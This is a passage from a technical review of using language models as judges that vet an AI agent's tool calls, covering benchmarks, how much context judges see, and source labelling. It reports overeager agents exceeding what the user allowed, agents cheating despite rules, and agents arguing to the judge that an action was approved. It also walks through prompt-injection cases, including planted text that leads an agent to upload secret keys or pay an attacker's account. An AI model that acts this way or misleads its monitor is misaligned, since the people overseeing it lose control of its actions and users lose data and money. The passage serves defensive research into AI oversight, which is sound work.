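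ReVeR uses a model with 4 billion parameters. Training on a larger model's examples raised its average accuracy at choosing the better of two answers from 57.0% to 68.1% across eleven tests. Liu and Wang then trained the generator further, rewarding it whenever its criteria led the judge to the preferred answer. Average accuracy rose to 69.1%, but the criteria matched those of RubricBench's experts less closely. The F1 for this match fell from 32.1 to 27.0 on general chat and from 46.3 to 38.1 on requests with detailed instructions.

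The extra training had replaced some explicit requirements, such as writing entirely in Spanish, with general qualities such as accuracy. It gave no reward when two answers tied, and graded principles break ties more often than hard rules do. A guardrail developer who tuned a generator only on the judge's accuracy could get a similar result, with "send only to the sales team" replaced by "handle data responsibly". The test score might not fall, but the judge would have less specific guidance for unfamiliar cases.

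### Testing a criterion against the harm

A rule about an agent's actions allows a more direct test, which is to attempt the harmful action with the rule in force. Chen and Cong (2025), in *AGENTGUARD*, built a prototype that does this before an agent goes into use:

1. The agent's own model lists ways of combining its tools that could cause harm.
2. It writes a test case for each one and runs it in a controlled environment to confirm that the harm occurs.
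3. A model writes a constraint intended to prevent the harm.
4. The system applies the constraint and runs the test case again. If the harm no longer occurs, the constraint passes.

Chen and Cong tried the prototype on one coding agent, Aider, using GPT-4o to write rules for SELinux, a Linux security system that controls which programs can access which files. Very few of the rules both could be applied and passed the test. GPT-4o repeatedly used file labels that did not exist, such as `sensitive_t` for sensitive files, and failed to create them properly when asked. In the first step, it also described attacks that required tools the agent did not have. Newer models would probably write better rules, but a reviewer who only read these rules could easily have missed that many would not work.

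The last step checks only that the harm stops. A rule that prevented the agent from writing any file would pass, so the test also needs harmless tasks that must still succeed. For example, the agent could try to send the sales report to a contractor, which should be blocked, and then to the team, which should be allowed. Even then, the test cannot reveal a risk that the model did not identify in the first step.

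### Criteria drift

People often notice a missing criterion only when they see an output that should have failed. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) named this "criteria drift" after watching nine practitioners use EvalGen, the researchers' tool for building automated graders. The practitioners used it to evaluate a language model that extracted the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. EvalGen suggested criteria, the practitioners edited them and marked outputs as good or bad, and the tool searched for automated checks that matched those marks.

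Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them, for example, began with the rule that every extracted entity must be a proper noun, but after seeing how often the model broke it, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," another participant said.

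Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully settle the criteria before people have judged some outputs. That is a strong conclusion to draw from nine people doing one task in sessions of about an hour. A larger study, *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2024), supports the basic finding. Ten experts (dietitians and maths teachers), ten lay users and five language models wrote criteria for chatbot answers after reading only the prompt, then revised them after reading three answers.

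People and models used the answers differently. When an answer recommended diets that a dietitian considered potentially harmful, the dietitian added a criterion excluding them. The models mostly added criteria describing what the answers already contained. One model's criteria required an explanation of the glycemic index, a measure of how quickly food raises blood sugar, while a dietitian wanted the term left out. All three groups' criteria also became more alike, which led Szymanski and colleagues to ask whether people were discovering what they wanted or fitting their standards to the examples. The models dated from 2024 and had only a minimal prompt, so newer ones may be more critical.

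ReVeR's results offer some support for writing criteria without seeing answers. Its first version matched the criteria of RubricBench's experts better than two systems did that had learned to write criteria by comparing good and bad answers. On general chat, its F1 was 32.1, compared with 22.8 and 23.6 for the other two. But the experts had also worked from the instruction alone, which gave ReVeR an advantage.

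None of these studies involved an agent's actions, where the two kinds of drift would have different consequences. If a reviewer sees the agent share the sales report through a link that anyone can open, adding "the link must open only for the sales team" fixes a real omission. But if the agent often deletes a few extra files along with the drafts, a reviewer might get used to it and relax "delete only drafts" to "delete mostly drafts". The agent's habits would then have changed what it is allowed to do without the user's agreement.

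A company can set the criteria before each session and still learn from outputs if people use past transcripts to revise the generator's instructions between sessions. They can add rules to close gaps revealed by what the agent did, but they should base any loosening of a rule on evidence of what users want.

### Is the fault in the criteria or in the judge?

When a guardrail lets a harmful action through, the criteria may have left out the risk or the judge may have misapplied them. Zhang and colleagues separated these causes by keeping the judge the same and changing only the criteria. The table shows how often four judges chose the better of two chatbot answers.

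| Judge | No criteria | Its own criteria | Experts' criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |

Guessing would score 50%. The scores without criteria are so low because the researchers favoured difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer or looked more polished. Better criteria added 22 to 28 points, so the judges could apply good criteria much more reliably than they could write them. The gap was widest on the safety questions, about 80 pairs, where Gemini 3 Flash with one method scored 25.3% using its own criteria and 91.3% using the experts'.

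Bad criteria can be worse than none. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites an experiment in which criteria generated by a simple method lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on one test from 55.6% to 42.9%.

The judges still made mistakes with the experts' criteria, though some of these cases may have had no clear right answer. One judge noted that an answer failed a mandatory requirement, then chose it anyway because it explained the problem better. Liu and Wang describe a clearer mistake, in which two systems wrote the same rule that an answer must contain the letter "p" at least 15 times. ReVeR's judge counted with a short program and correctly preferred an answer with 16, while the other judge only read the answers and preferred one with 13.

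*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tests whether a judge applies a criterion by reversing the criterion's meaning and leaving the answer unchanged, which should reverse the verdict. On medical conversations, the verdict changed for only 16.8% of answers from one model and 32.2% of answers from another. A small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the reversed criteria, so some reversals may have been faulty, although the researchers checked them by hand.

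A similar experiment for a guardrail would use recorded tool calls, both dangerous and harmless. People who had seen the consequences, but not the criteria, would label each one. The judge would then rule on every call twice, once with generated criteria and once with criteria written by experts. A separate group of people would do the same, following each list literally even where they disagreed with it. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

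| Correct verdicts | Judge applies the criteria | People apply the criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Generated criteria | 78% | 80% |
| Experts' criteria | 90% | 97% |

In this example, people score 17 points lower with the generated criteria than with the experts' criteria, and this gap measures the fault in the generated criteria. With the experts' criteria, the judge scores 7 points lower than people, and this gap measures its errors in applying them. The developer should improve the generator first because the generated criteria cause the larger loss.

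Errors in the criteria and errors in how the judge applies them can also cancel out. If the judge scored 88% with the generated criteria and people following them literally scored 80%, the judge would probably be ignoring some bad criteria and relying on its general sense of harm. Training it to follow the criteria more strictly would then make its verdicts worse until someone fixed the criteria.

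## How much of the agent's transcript should the judge see?

To apply a criterion such as "delete only what the user named", a judge needs the proposed tool call and the user's message. It could also read the agent's earlier calls, what the tools returned, and what the agent wrote about its plans. Each addition may supply a missing fact, but it also makes the input longer and more expensive to process, and may bring in text from an attacker or from the agent the judge is checking.

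Caldwell and colleagues measured how these additions affect accuracy and cost. In their benchmark, ScopeJudge, they had eight judges rule on the same 4,897 tool calls and varied how much of the transcript each judge read.

### The ScopeJudge test

The calls come from 100 sessions in which agents built on five models attempted security-testing tasks. Sessions ranged from 6 to 170 calls and averaged 49. In each of the 30 tasks, the most direct route to the goal was designed to cross a limit in the user's request, such as a computer the agent had to leave alone. Even so, only 7.7% of the calls, or roughly 380, broke a limit.

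Five professional security testers, all co-authors of the paper, labelled every call after reading the whole session up to that point, and the majority label counted as correct. The testers agreed unanimously on 88.1% of the calls. Each tester's F1 against the majority of the others ranged from 0.63 to 0.89 and averaged 0.78, so even an excellent judge would score well below 1.

The expert testers disagreed on more calls than there were violations, so at least 200 of the calls labelled acceptable had one or two testers objecting. Some of the judges' "false alarms" are therefore defensible.

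Every judge received the same short policy, under which a judge allows only calls that stay within what the user's instruction authorises. The policy also covers indirect violations, such as reusing somebody else's credentials. It does not list forbidden computers or actions.

### One call at five levels of context

In one example, modelled on a real session, an agent was assessing a company's helpdesk website from an analyst's account. The user allowed it to read the tickets visible to that account but forbade it to change who owned a ticket. The agent found an internal web address for reassigning tickets and proposed a request that would make the analyst the owner of ticket 8105.

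For a pre-execution gate, the function *φ* selects what the judge reads besides the policy. The user's message is *u*, the proposed call is *a*, an earlier call and its output are *a*ᵢ and *o*ᵢ, and *σ* is a summary that the judge's own model writes in a separate call.

| Level | *φ*(*h*, *a*) | What it adds in the helpdesk case |
|---|---|---|
| Policy only | *a* | The agent wants to assign ticket 8105 to "analyst" |
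| User's message | *u*, *a* | The user forbade changes of ownership |
| Past calls | *u*, all *a*ᵢ, *a* | The agent had tried ticket numbers in sequence and searched for "escalation" and "handoff" |
| Summarised outputs | *u*, all (*a*ᵢ, *σ*(*o*ᵢ)), *a* | The site was hiding a ticket from this account, and its documentation reserved the reassignment address for operations staff |
| Full transcript | *h*, *a* | The site's complete responses, and the agent's messages and reasoning |

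The user's message determines the verdict in this case. Without it, the judge would have to guess whether an analyst may reassign tickets, which is ordinary work at many helpdesks. The earlier calls and outputs explain why the agent wanted ticket 8105, but they don't change the verdict.

The judge needs some history to assess other calls, such as a command that runs a script the agent saved earlier. A judge with no memory also can't detect when an agent rewords a refused call, so the agent could keep trying until one version gets through.

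### What more context did to accuracy

With the policy alone, median recall was 0.005, so the typical judge missed nearly every violation. Only GPT-5.4-mini caught a sizable share, with recall of 0.25. Adding the user's message raised recall to between 0.60 and 0.94.

Caldwell and colleagues' experiment shows that a general rule to stay within the user's limits is useless unless the judge knows those limits. The policy they tested refers to an instruction that the policy-only judge never received. They conclude that any fixed policy is structurally unable to enforce the limits of a task, but the experiment doesn't support a claim that broad. A policy with concrete bans, such as a $75 refund limit, would have given the judge something to apply without the instruction.

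History beyond the user's message helped some judges and hurt others. The table gives recall followed by F1 for seven of the eight.

| Judge | User's message | Past calls | Summarised outputs | Full transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 0.79 / 0.53 | 0.87 / 0.64 | 0.86 / 0.64 | 0.86 / 0.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.94 / 0.55 | 0.86 / 0.59 | 0.86 / 0.59 | 0.84 / 0.60 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.80 / 0.52 | 0.65 / 0.52 | 0.71 / 0.57 | 0.65 / 0.54 |
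| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.81 / 0.55 | 0.43 / 0.49 | 0.40 / 0.48 | 0.44 / 0.50 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.87 / 0.50 | 0.76 / 0.41 | 0.69 / 0.38 | 0.63 / 0.36 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 0.60 / 0.43 | 0.50 / 0.38 | 0.49 / 0.41 | 0.60 / 0.47 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.91 / 0.43 | 0.59 / 0.36 | 0.79 / 0.42 | 0.65 / 0.37 |

GLM-5.2, an open-weights model, had the best F1 of any judge, 0.66, when it read the full transcript. That is below the experts' average but slightly above the lowest-scoring expert's F1. Four of the eight judges had their best F1 when they read only the user's message. One of those four, Trinity Large, is not in the table.

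Including past calls lowered recall for every judge in the table except GLM-5.2, but not always in the same way. Claude Sonnet 4.6 became more lenient, stopping 5.6% of calls instead of 14.7%. Its precision rose from 0.42 to 0.58, but its recall nearly halved. A stricter instruction might recover some of the lost recall. GPT-5.4-mini still stopped about a fifth of all calls but chose them less accurately, so its precision and recall both fell, which stricter instructions would not fix.

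The experiment doesn't show why history had these effects. One possible reason is its length, and another is that the judges were reviewing recordings in which earlier violations had already been carried out. A judge that sees an agent use a forbidden address several times without objection may treat the next use as normal. A working gate would have blocked some of those earlier calls, so its judge would see fewer past violations.

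Tool outputs made less difference than past calls did. Adding summaries of them changed F1 by about 0.05 at most for the judges in the table. Going from summaries to the full transcript adds both the raw outputs and the agent's reasoning, so their effects can't be separated.

### Costs and recommended settings

A thousand verdicts from GLM-5.2 cost $1.38 with the user's message, $3.22 with past calls and $6.01 with the full transcript. With Claude Opus 4.8, the same inputs cost $4.20, $9.76 and $17.64. Summarising outputs saves little money because a model has to read each one first. With Qwen3.6-35B, summaries cost $2.58, more than the $1.77 for the full transcript.

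Caldwell and colleagues recommend GLM-5.2, given the agent's past calls, where cost matters. It caught 87% of violations with a precision of 0.50. Where a single missed violation would be unacceptable, they recommend Claude Opus 4.8, given only the user's message, which caught 94% with a precision of 0.39. In an average session of 49 calls, GLM-5.2 would stop six or seven, about half of them wrongly, and Opus would stop about nine, five or six of them wrongly. The false-positive rates are roughly 7% for GLM-5.2 and 12.5% for Opus.

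These results all come from one kind of work, mainly website security testing. Each combination of judge and context ran only once, so small differences in the table may be noise. Two of the judge models had also produced some of the sessions, which could have biased their verdicts.

The largest gap is that no session contained text designed to deceive the judge. The scores for the fuller levels therefore measure how much outputs and reasoning help when nobody is using them to mislead the judge, and Caldwell and colleagues describe their results as an upper limit on how much those inputs can safely help.

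### What the products show their judges

The three products make different selections from the transcript.

| Part of the transcript | Auto mode | Codex Auto-review | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's messages | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Earlier tool calls | Yes, except read-only lookups | Relevant ones | Through the chat history |
| Tool outputs | No | Relevant ones | Not specified |
| Agent's visible messages | No | Yes | Through the chat history |
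| Agent's hidden reasoning | No | No | Not specified |

The part of the transcript that auto mode shows its judge is closest to ScopeJudge's "past calls". Claude Code also removes the descriptions the agent attaches to its calls, leaving only the part that will run, and gives the judge the project's CLAUDE.md instructions. Anthropic describes these inputs for reviews that Claude Code itself requests from the judge. In a newer arrangement, Anthropic's server can review actions as part of the session.

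Anthropic chose these inputs after comparing alternatives. When the judge also read the agent's messages and the tool results, it did worse on a test set of overeager actions. Anthropic suspects that a shorter transcript is easier to read and gives the agent less chance to influence the judge. A judge that read only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions users had clearly asked for.

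Anthropic published no figures for these variants. Its set of real overeager actions has only 52 cases, so each verdict changes the error rate by about two percentage points.

Without the user's message, auto mode's judge, which then saw only tool calls, blocked too much, while nearly all of ScopeJudge's judges allowed almost everything. The difference probably comes from the policies. Auto mode has concrete block rules that identify dangerous actions without the user's message, so the message mainly serves to excuse an action. In ScopeJudge, the user's message contains the limits themselves. A judge needs the message both to know the limits and to recognize when an action is excused, but whether it blocks too much or too little without the message depends on how much the policy already forbids.

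ScopeJudge only partly supports Anthropic's choice to remove prose and outputs. Auto mode originally ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model whose recall fell most when it read past calls. That drop may not have occurred in auto mode, where Sonnet had a much longer prompt and more specific rules. Sonnet also did not do noticeably worse with the full transcript than with past calls. The evidence for Anthropic's choice is therefore mixed on sessions without hostile text, and security is the stronger reason for it.

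OpenAI gives its Codex reviewer more of the transcript, in what it describes as a compact form that includes the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and the relevant tool calls and outputs. The reviewer can also run read-only checks to fill in missing context, though it rarely does. These checks provide better evidence than the agent's statements about the same facts.

According to Trębacz and colleagues, the reviewer is a separate agent because Codex is optimised to finish the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval requirement as an obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether an action should run. But it still reads updates written by an agent under that pressure. In tests by people and by other models, attackers sometimes misled the reviewer into approving commands that the user had not approved. Trębacz and colleagues don't report which inputs were responsible,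 or how the reviewer performs without the agent's updates.

Google Cloud passes its judge the user's current prompt, the chat history, the list of available tools, the company's constraints and the proposed call. It doesn't specify in its overview whether the chat history includes tool outputs, but some of the constraints it suggests would be hard to apply without them. For example, to apply a rule that the agent may ship only to validated addresses, the judge needs evidence that the address was validated, and the agent's own claim is weak evidence.

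Google also lets a company turn off the check against the user's intent, so that the verdict depends only on the constraints. This works for a fixed refund limit, but it gives the judge no basis for enforcing a limit that the user set and the company's rules don't mention.

### Why the agent's words and tool outputs can sway a judge

A developer can label a passage as untrusted and tell the judge to be sceptical of it, but the judge still has to read the passage to follow that instruction.

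Showing the judge the agent's messages is risky because the agent may argue in them for the action under review, and nobody argues against it. Anthropic gives the examples of an agent writing that the user "implicitly approved it earlier" or that a target is "definitely agent-owned". The agent may believe these claims. An overeager agent that has misread the user's request will describe the action as approved, and a judge that accepts this description repeats the mistake it was supposed to catch.

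Tool outputs carry a different risk, since outsiders can write them. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the project's `.env` file, which typically holds passwords and access keys, to a web address "for validation". The agent obeys and proposes the upload. Reading the file would show the judge an apparent reason for the upload. Without it, the judge sees only that the agent is about to send secrets to an address the user never mentioned, which is enough to block the call.

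Removing tool outputs from the judge's input also makes it harder for one piece of text to deceive both the agent and the judge. The attacker must get the agent to propose a tool call that looks acceptable to a judge that never saw the attack. This protection is incomplete because the agent can copy text from an attacker's page into a tool call.

The agent's hidden reasoning can be useful to a monitor with another purpose. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) includes tasks in which a monitor looks for signs that a cue in the prompt influenced a model's answer. Monitors that saw only the final answer did much worse than those that could read the reasoning, possibly because many answers didn't mention the connection to the cue.

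Those monitors were looking for the cause of an answer. A gate has to decide whether the user authorised an action, and it can often do so without evidence of the agent's motive. Anthropic and OpenAI both treat monitoring of the reasoning as a complement to the gate. The gate may catch an action that breaks a rule even when the model's reasoning hides its motive, and monitoring may reveal a harmful plan when the actions look harmless.

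### What a judge misses without them

The main drawback is that the judge can't determine where a name or number came from. In one incident at Anthropic, a user told an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared cluster of computers. The agent listed the jobs, picked the one whose name seemed closest and tried to delete it. A judge that reads only the user's message and the tool calls can see that the agent chose, say, "job abc123", but not whether that identifier came from the list or the agent made it up. Anthropic accepts this drawback in exchange for better protection against prompt injection.

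The documentation for auto mode describes a similar problem with deletions. A command may refer to a folder through a variable, a name that stands for a value set elsewhere. If the variable isn't set in the part of the transcript that the judge can read, the judge can't determine what the command would delete, so it blocks the command. The agent can retry with the folder's full path written out, or the user can name the path, so that the judge can read it.

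The judge also misses facts that the agent has looked up correctly. An agent may run a command to find out whether a code repository is public, but auto mode's judge sees only the command, not its output. According to Anthropic, the user can supply this fact in a message. Anthropic announced in August 2026 that Claude Code had begun to give the judge some such facts directly.

Removing the agent's messages can make the user's replies harder to interpret. Suppose an agent lists three branches and asks whether to delete them, and the user answers "yes". A judge that can't see the question can't determine what the user agreed to. Auto mode's requirement that the user name the exact action suits a judge with this limitation, but the user must then write a longer reply to get a legitimate action approved.

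### Long transcripts

A judge that sees the whole transcript may still use it poorly. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tests whether models can assess the quality of each step an agent takes, though not specifically its safety. On the longest quarter of sessions, accuracy fell by 3.8 to 13.5 percentage points. The models' ability to find the first mistake fell further, by 10.8 to 21.7 points.

Judges differ in how well they handle long transcripts. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven monitors on artificial agent sessions that were lengthened from 2 turns to 64. Two of the monitors were nearly perfect on short sessions but barely better than chance on long ones, and their results on short sessions did not predict the decline. Anthropic, by contrast, reports that the share of dangerous commands auto mode blocked stayed flat as sessions grew. A developer therefore has to test its own judge on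 sessions as long as those it will review.

### Limits that disappear when a history is shortened

An agent's transcript can outgrow its model's context window, the amount of text the model can read at once. The agent's software then usually has a model summarise the session, discards the old transcript and continues from the summary, a process called compaction. If a user stated a limit on the agent's actions only once, that limit remains in the agent's context only if the summary includes it.

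Most of the research on this problem concerns the agent doing the work rather than its judge. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild a program from scratch under three rules: they could not copy the original program, they could not use the internet, and their version had to be original. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. The model writes each new summary from the previous one, so a rule that has been left out rarely reappears.

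The instructions for writing the summaries explicitly asked for constraints that should persist, but Claude Opus 4.6 still left out an average of 0.51 rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73.

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions, in which users had given 269 instructions before a compaction. The summaries lost 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, 35.9% of those about how to work, and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. One likely reason is that a summary preserves what the agent needs to continue, and an agent can continue without remembering a prohibition. It can also recover a forgotten feature from the files it has written, but "don't touch the payment code" may exist only in the conversation. Language models extracted and checked the instructions. The overall loss was 19% with one checking model and 24.5% with a second.

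A summary can also change what the task appears to be. In an example from *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), the summary leaves out the user's limit on deleting email and describes the task as deleting promotional and spam messages. The agent then has a clear goal and no sign that a condition is missing.

How often a lost rule leads to a harmful action is less certain. In the program-building task, the agents that cheated had begun before the first compaction, so missing rules cannot explain when the cheating started. *Ghost in the Context* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reports no unsafe proposals in 90 trials of a controlled test of agents' behaviour. An agent that has lost a rule may have no reason to break it, or may avoid the forbidden action out of general caution.

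Losing a limit matters more directly for a judge, because its job is to enforce that limit. Auto mode's judge treats a limit such as "wait until I review before deploying" as a reason to block, even when its default rules would allow the action. It finds the limit by rereading the transcript at every check, but Anthropic warns that compaction can remove the message that stated it. Both the agent and the judge may then lose the limit at once, so the judge can't back up the agent's memory. ScopeJudge could not have revealed this problem because every transcript fit within the judges' context windows.

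Where the software stores a rule strongly affects whether the rule reaches the model intact. Santos-Grueiro replayed recorded sessions while limiting the space available for context. Rules in a protected area, such as the agent's system instructions, always reached the model. When he stored the same rules as ordinary task history, the software dropped them, weakened them or kept them only by exceeding the space limit.

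A developer could therefore keep the user's messages outside compaction and pass them to the judge word for word. *Lost in Context Compaction* proposes having a model extract the user's limits and store them separately from the summary. Exact copies avoid the risk that the model misses a limit or rewords it badly, but they take up more space. If the active rules no longer fit, Santos-Grueiro recommends that the software stop rather than continue with an incomplete set.

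Storing the messages separately addresses only deletion. *Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes deletion from a second problem, in which a rule is still present but the model attends to it less as the context grows. Auto mode may help with both because it removes tool outputs and the agent's prose from the transcript. The shorter transcript takes longer to fill the judge's context window and leaves less text around the user's instructions.

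## What should the judge be told about sources and surroundings?

Suppose an agent has fixed a bug in a company's payment code and proposes the command `git push origin main`, which uploads the fix. "Origin" is a nickname that somebody set up earlier for a repository's address. The push is routine if that repository is the team's private one, but it publishes the company's code if the repository is public. A judge could read the command, the code and the user's request in full and still not know which repository would receive the code.

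The judge sometimes needs an environment fact, which is a statement about the systems the agent is working on, such as who can see a repository. In other cases it needs a source description, which states where a piece of content came from and how far to trust that source.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SameFact*, measured how much a single fact changes a verdict. They wrote 300 pairs of cases. Both cases in a pair have the same task, history and proposed tool call, but one stated fact makes the call safe in the first and unsafe in the second. Six models, acting as judges, blocked at most 2% of the safe calls and between 53% and 74% of the unsafe ones. False alarms were rare, but every model missed at least a quarter of the dangers, even though the prompt stated the decisive fact. The table shows how much more often the models blocked the unsafe version, depending on the kind of fact.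 (A registry is a site from which other people download software.)

| Fact that differs | Example of the unsafe version | Increase in blocking |
|---|---|---|
| An explicit rule | The release rule excludes delivery to this registry | 84–95 points |
| A property of the object | One component has an open repair record | 49–95 points |
| A record of authorisation | The delivery ledger has no entry for this recipient | 38–69 points |
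| Scope or consent | Distribution is for internal staging only | 31–47 points |

The models responded best to facts worded as rules. "Distribution is for internal staging only" implies much the same ban as the release rule, but the judge has to infer it. An operator may therefore get better verdicts by stating both a fact and what it implies. Some of the misses may be defensible, since two human reviewers agreed that the call was unsafe in only 107 of the 120 pairs they checked.

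The same facts influenced a model less when it was choosing its own next step than when it was judging. GLM-4.7-Flash blocked 59% of the unsafe calls as a judge but made 98% of them as an agent. The judge therefore still needs to be told that a repository is public, even if the agent has been told.

Some models use such facts much more reliably than others. In the authorisation test by Jing and colleagues, Qwen3.5-27B and gpt-oss-safeguard both had perfect scores on the prose cases, while Nemotron, an NVIDIA model, allowed 58 of the 80 forbidden operations.

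### Who wrote it, how it arrived and what authority it carries

A source description should cover who wrote the content, how it arrived and what the author has authority to decide, because the judge may have reason to trust one and not another. For example, a colleague may forward a supplier's invoice by email. The judge may have good reason to trust the colleague and the company's mail system, but that doesn't verify the account number, which the supplier wrote. The supplier has the authority to state how much the company owes, but not to choose which company account the money comes from.

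Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, propose four conditions that an action must meet:

- **Source authorisation:** the instructions behind the action come from an authenticated source, such as the logged-in user.
- **Task alignment:** the session as a whole still pursues a permitted goal that the user set.
- **Action alignment:** this particular action serves that goal.
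- **Data isolation:** information goes only where its source has permission to send it.

Pushing private code to a public repository can meet the first three conditions and still break data isolation. The user asked for a push and the push serves the task, but the code isn't allowed in that repository.

Under Siu and colleagues' framework, an outside instruction is a prompt injection only if the resulting action also fails to serve the user's task. If a user asks an agent to follow a recipe from a website, the instruction to bake at 350°F comes from an unauthenticated source but is not an injection, because it serves the user's goal. If an agent is summarising an email that tells it to send customer data to a stranger, that instruction is an injection because sending the data is not part of the task.

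One of their own examples shows a problem with this definition. A user asks a cooking assistant to order ingredients, and the recipe page contains the text "use payment method ending in 9876". Paying serves the order, but a website should not choose the user's card, so Siu and colleagues count this as a violation. Their formal definition would nevertheless allow it. Leaving out task alignment and data isolation, the definition is

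secure ⇔ aligned ∧ (authenticated ∨ aligned)

where "aligned" means that the action serves the task. Whenever the action is aligned, the part in brackets is true as well, so the source of the instruction never affects the result. The exception was meant for cases like the baking temperature, but it covers the whole action. A judge can avoid this by checking each argument separately. The recipe may determine the ingredients, while the choice of card has to come from the user.

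### Labelling each argument

The framework also assumes that someone can determine which text caused the agent to act, which Siu and colleagues describe as an unsolved problem. It is easier to trace the value of a tool-call argument, because software can search for that value in the user's request and earlier tool outputs.

Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, describe a guardrail that does this. Ordinary software checks most calls against permissions derived from the user's request. When a language model reviews a call instead, its prompt can include one of three labels for each argument:

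| Label | Meaning | How the judge should treat it |
|---|---|---|
| `user` | The value appears word for word in the user's request | Strong support |
| `tool`, with the tool's name | The agent copied the value from that tool's output | Support only if the user asked the agent to get such a value there |
| `model` | The agent produced the value itself | A reason to deny if the argument is sensitive, unless the request clearly settles it |

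Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a named file, and an attacker's message tells the agent to use a different account. The legitimate and fraudulent payments would use the same tool and amount, but the labels would show that one account number came from the file reader and the other from the messaging tool. If the attacker's text were in another file, both labels would name the file reader, so ToolFence can also show the judge an excerpt of up to 400 characters from the source.

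Labels could tell auto mode's judge where an identifier such as "job abc123" came from without showing it the rest of the tool's output. Showing the judge excerpts of that output brings back some of the risk of manipulation, because an attacker may have written them. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) encloses excerpts in tags and instructs its judge to treat any command or claim of authority inside the tags as a sign of attack.

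*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) extends the tracing beyond arguments. Its guardrail also looks for support for the choice of tool and checks whether the context leaves only one reasonable interpretation of the request. "Cancel my job" would fail the last check if the user had two jobs running.

A correct source label doesn't guarantee that a value is safe to use. In one of ToolFence's tests, all five unauthorised proposals that passed every check came from a single task, in which the user's request gave the attacker's account as that of a "new landlord". The label `user` was correct, but somebody had deceived the user. Exact matching can also make a legitimate value look suspect. If the agent rewrites "next Friday" as a date, the date appears in neither the request nor a tool output, so the software would label it `model`.

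### Do source labels change verdicts?

There is little direct evidence on whether labels make guardrail judges more accurate. When Li and colleagues removed ToolFence's check on argument values, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 5.1% to 24.0% on one benchmark. This shows that the information is useful, but not that a language model uses it well, because software performs that check. Their ablations did not include a judge without the labels.

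The closest controlled test comes from fact-checking. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) swapped the "high" and "low" reliability labels on evidence and left the text and source names unchanged. In the paper's examples, the swap changed a small model's verdict in all five training runs, although the researchers wanted the verdict to stay the same. A judge used as a guardrail should respond to some labels, since an instruction to send money means something different from the user than from a stranger. But a judge that relies too heavily on labels could approve a harmful action because its source is labeled trusted.

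Marking untrusted text has had mixed results for agents. In Li and colleagues' comparison, a marking method called Spotlighting reduced the attack success rate on Qwen3-max from 21.2% to 11.2% on AgentDojo, but only from 76.3% to 74.4% on AgentLAB, where attacks unfold over many steps.

Giving the judge whole documents can make its verdicts worse, even when the documents are harmless. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five guardrail models on 6,795 harmful requests, first alone and then with five Wikipedia passages. The passages changed 10.9% of the verdicts on average, and 72% of those changes were from right to wrong. When the models judged chatbots' answers instead of requests, 8.4% of verdicts changed.

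The share of harmful changes was high partly because every request in the test was harmful and the models usually recognised this, so most verdicts could only change for the worse. Still, no verdict should have changed, because an encyclopedia article does not make a harmful request safe. A single passage caused most of the effect, and randomly chosen passages also changed verdicts. More reasoning and a prompt that explained the added context helped only slightly.

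These results come from chat guardrails from 2025 or earlier, and nobody has shown that judges of tool calls react the same way. The results still support giving a judge a label and a short excerpt instead of the full document.

### A risky source and an unsafe action

A judge that knows a source is hostile may block whatever the agent does after reading it, even if the agent does nothing wrong. Suppose a web page contains a hidden instruction to email a file, and the agent ignores it and writes the summary the user wanted. The judge might still block the summary because the page contained an attack.

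In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small guardrail model to report separately whether a source of risk is present and whether the agent's action is unsafe.

StepGuard learns this distinction from matched training examples. A model first writes a session in which an agent encounters a risk and acts unsafely. It then keeps everything before the unsafe step and writes two safe continuations, one in which the agent refuses the risky action and one in which it recognises the risk and completes the task another way. Since all three versions share the same history, StepGuard cannot learn to label an agent unsafe because of what it has read. A separate harmless session uses the same tools, so that StepGuard does not treat the tools themselves as dangerous. Including these harmless sessions raised F1 on one benchmark from 69.2 to 75.2.

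StepGuard averaged 84.8% accuracy on two tests of individual actions, compared with 81.3% for GPT-5.4. Both models scored 83.0% on three tests of whole sessions. An early version of StepGuard trained on only two of the eight kinds of risky source scored 74.9% on the other six. Training on all eight raised that score only to 76.8%, so most of what the model learned was not specific to one kind of source.

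Zheng and colleagues also used StepGuard to check an agent's actions before they ran. Across AgentDojo and AgentDyn, it reduced the average share of successful attacks by 77.3%, while the share of tasks the agent completed fell by 2.8 percentage points. AgentDyn is the harder test of source judgments because some of its tasks require the agent to follow legitimate instructions from third parties. With StepGuard, 9.3% of attacks succeeded on AgentDyn and 1.2% on AgentDojo.

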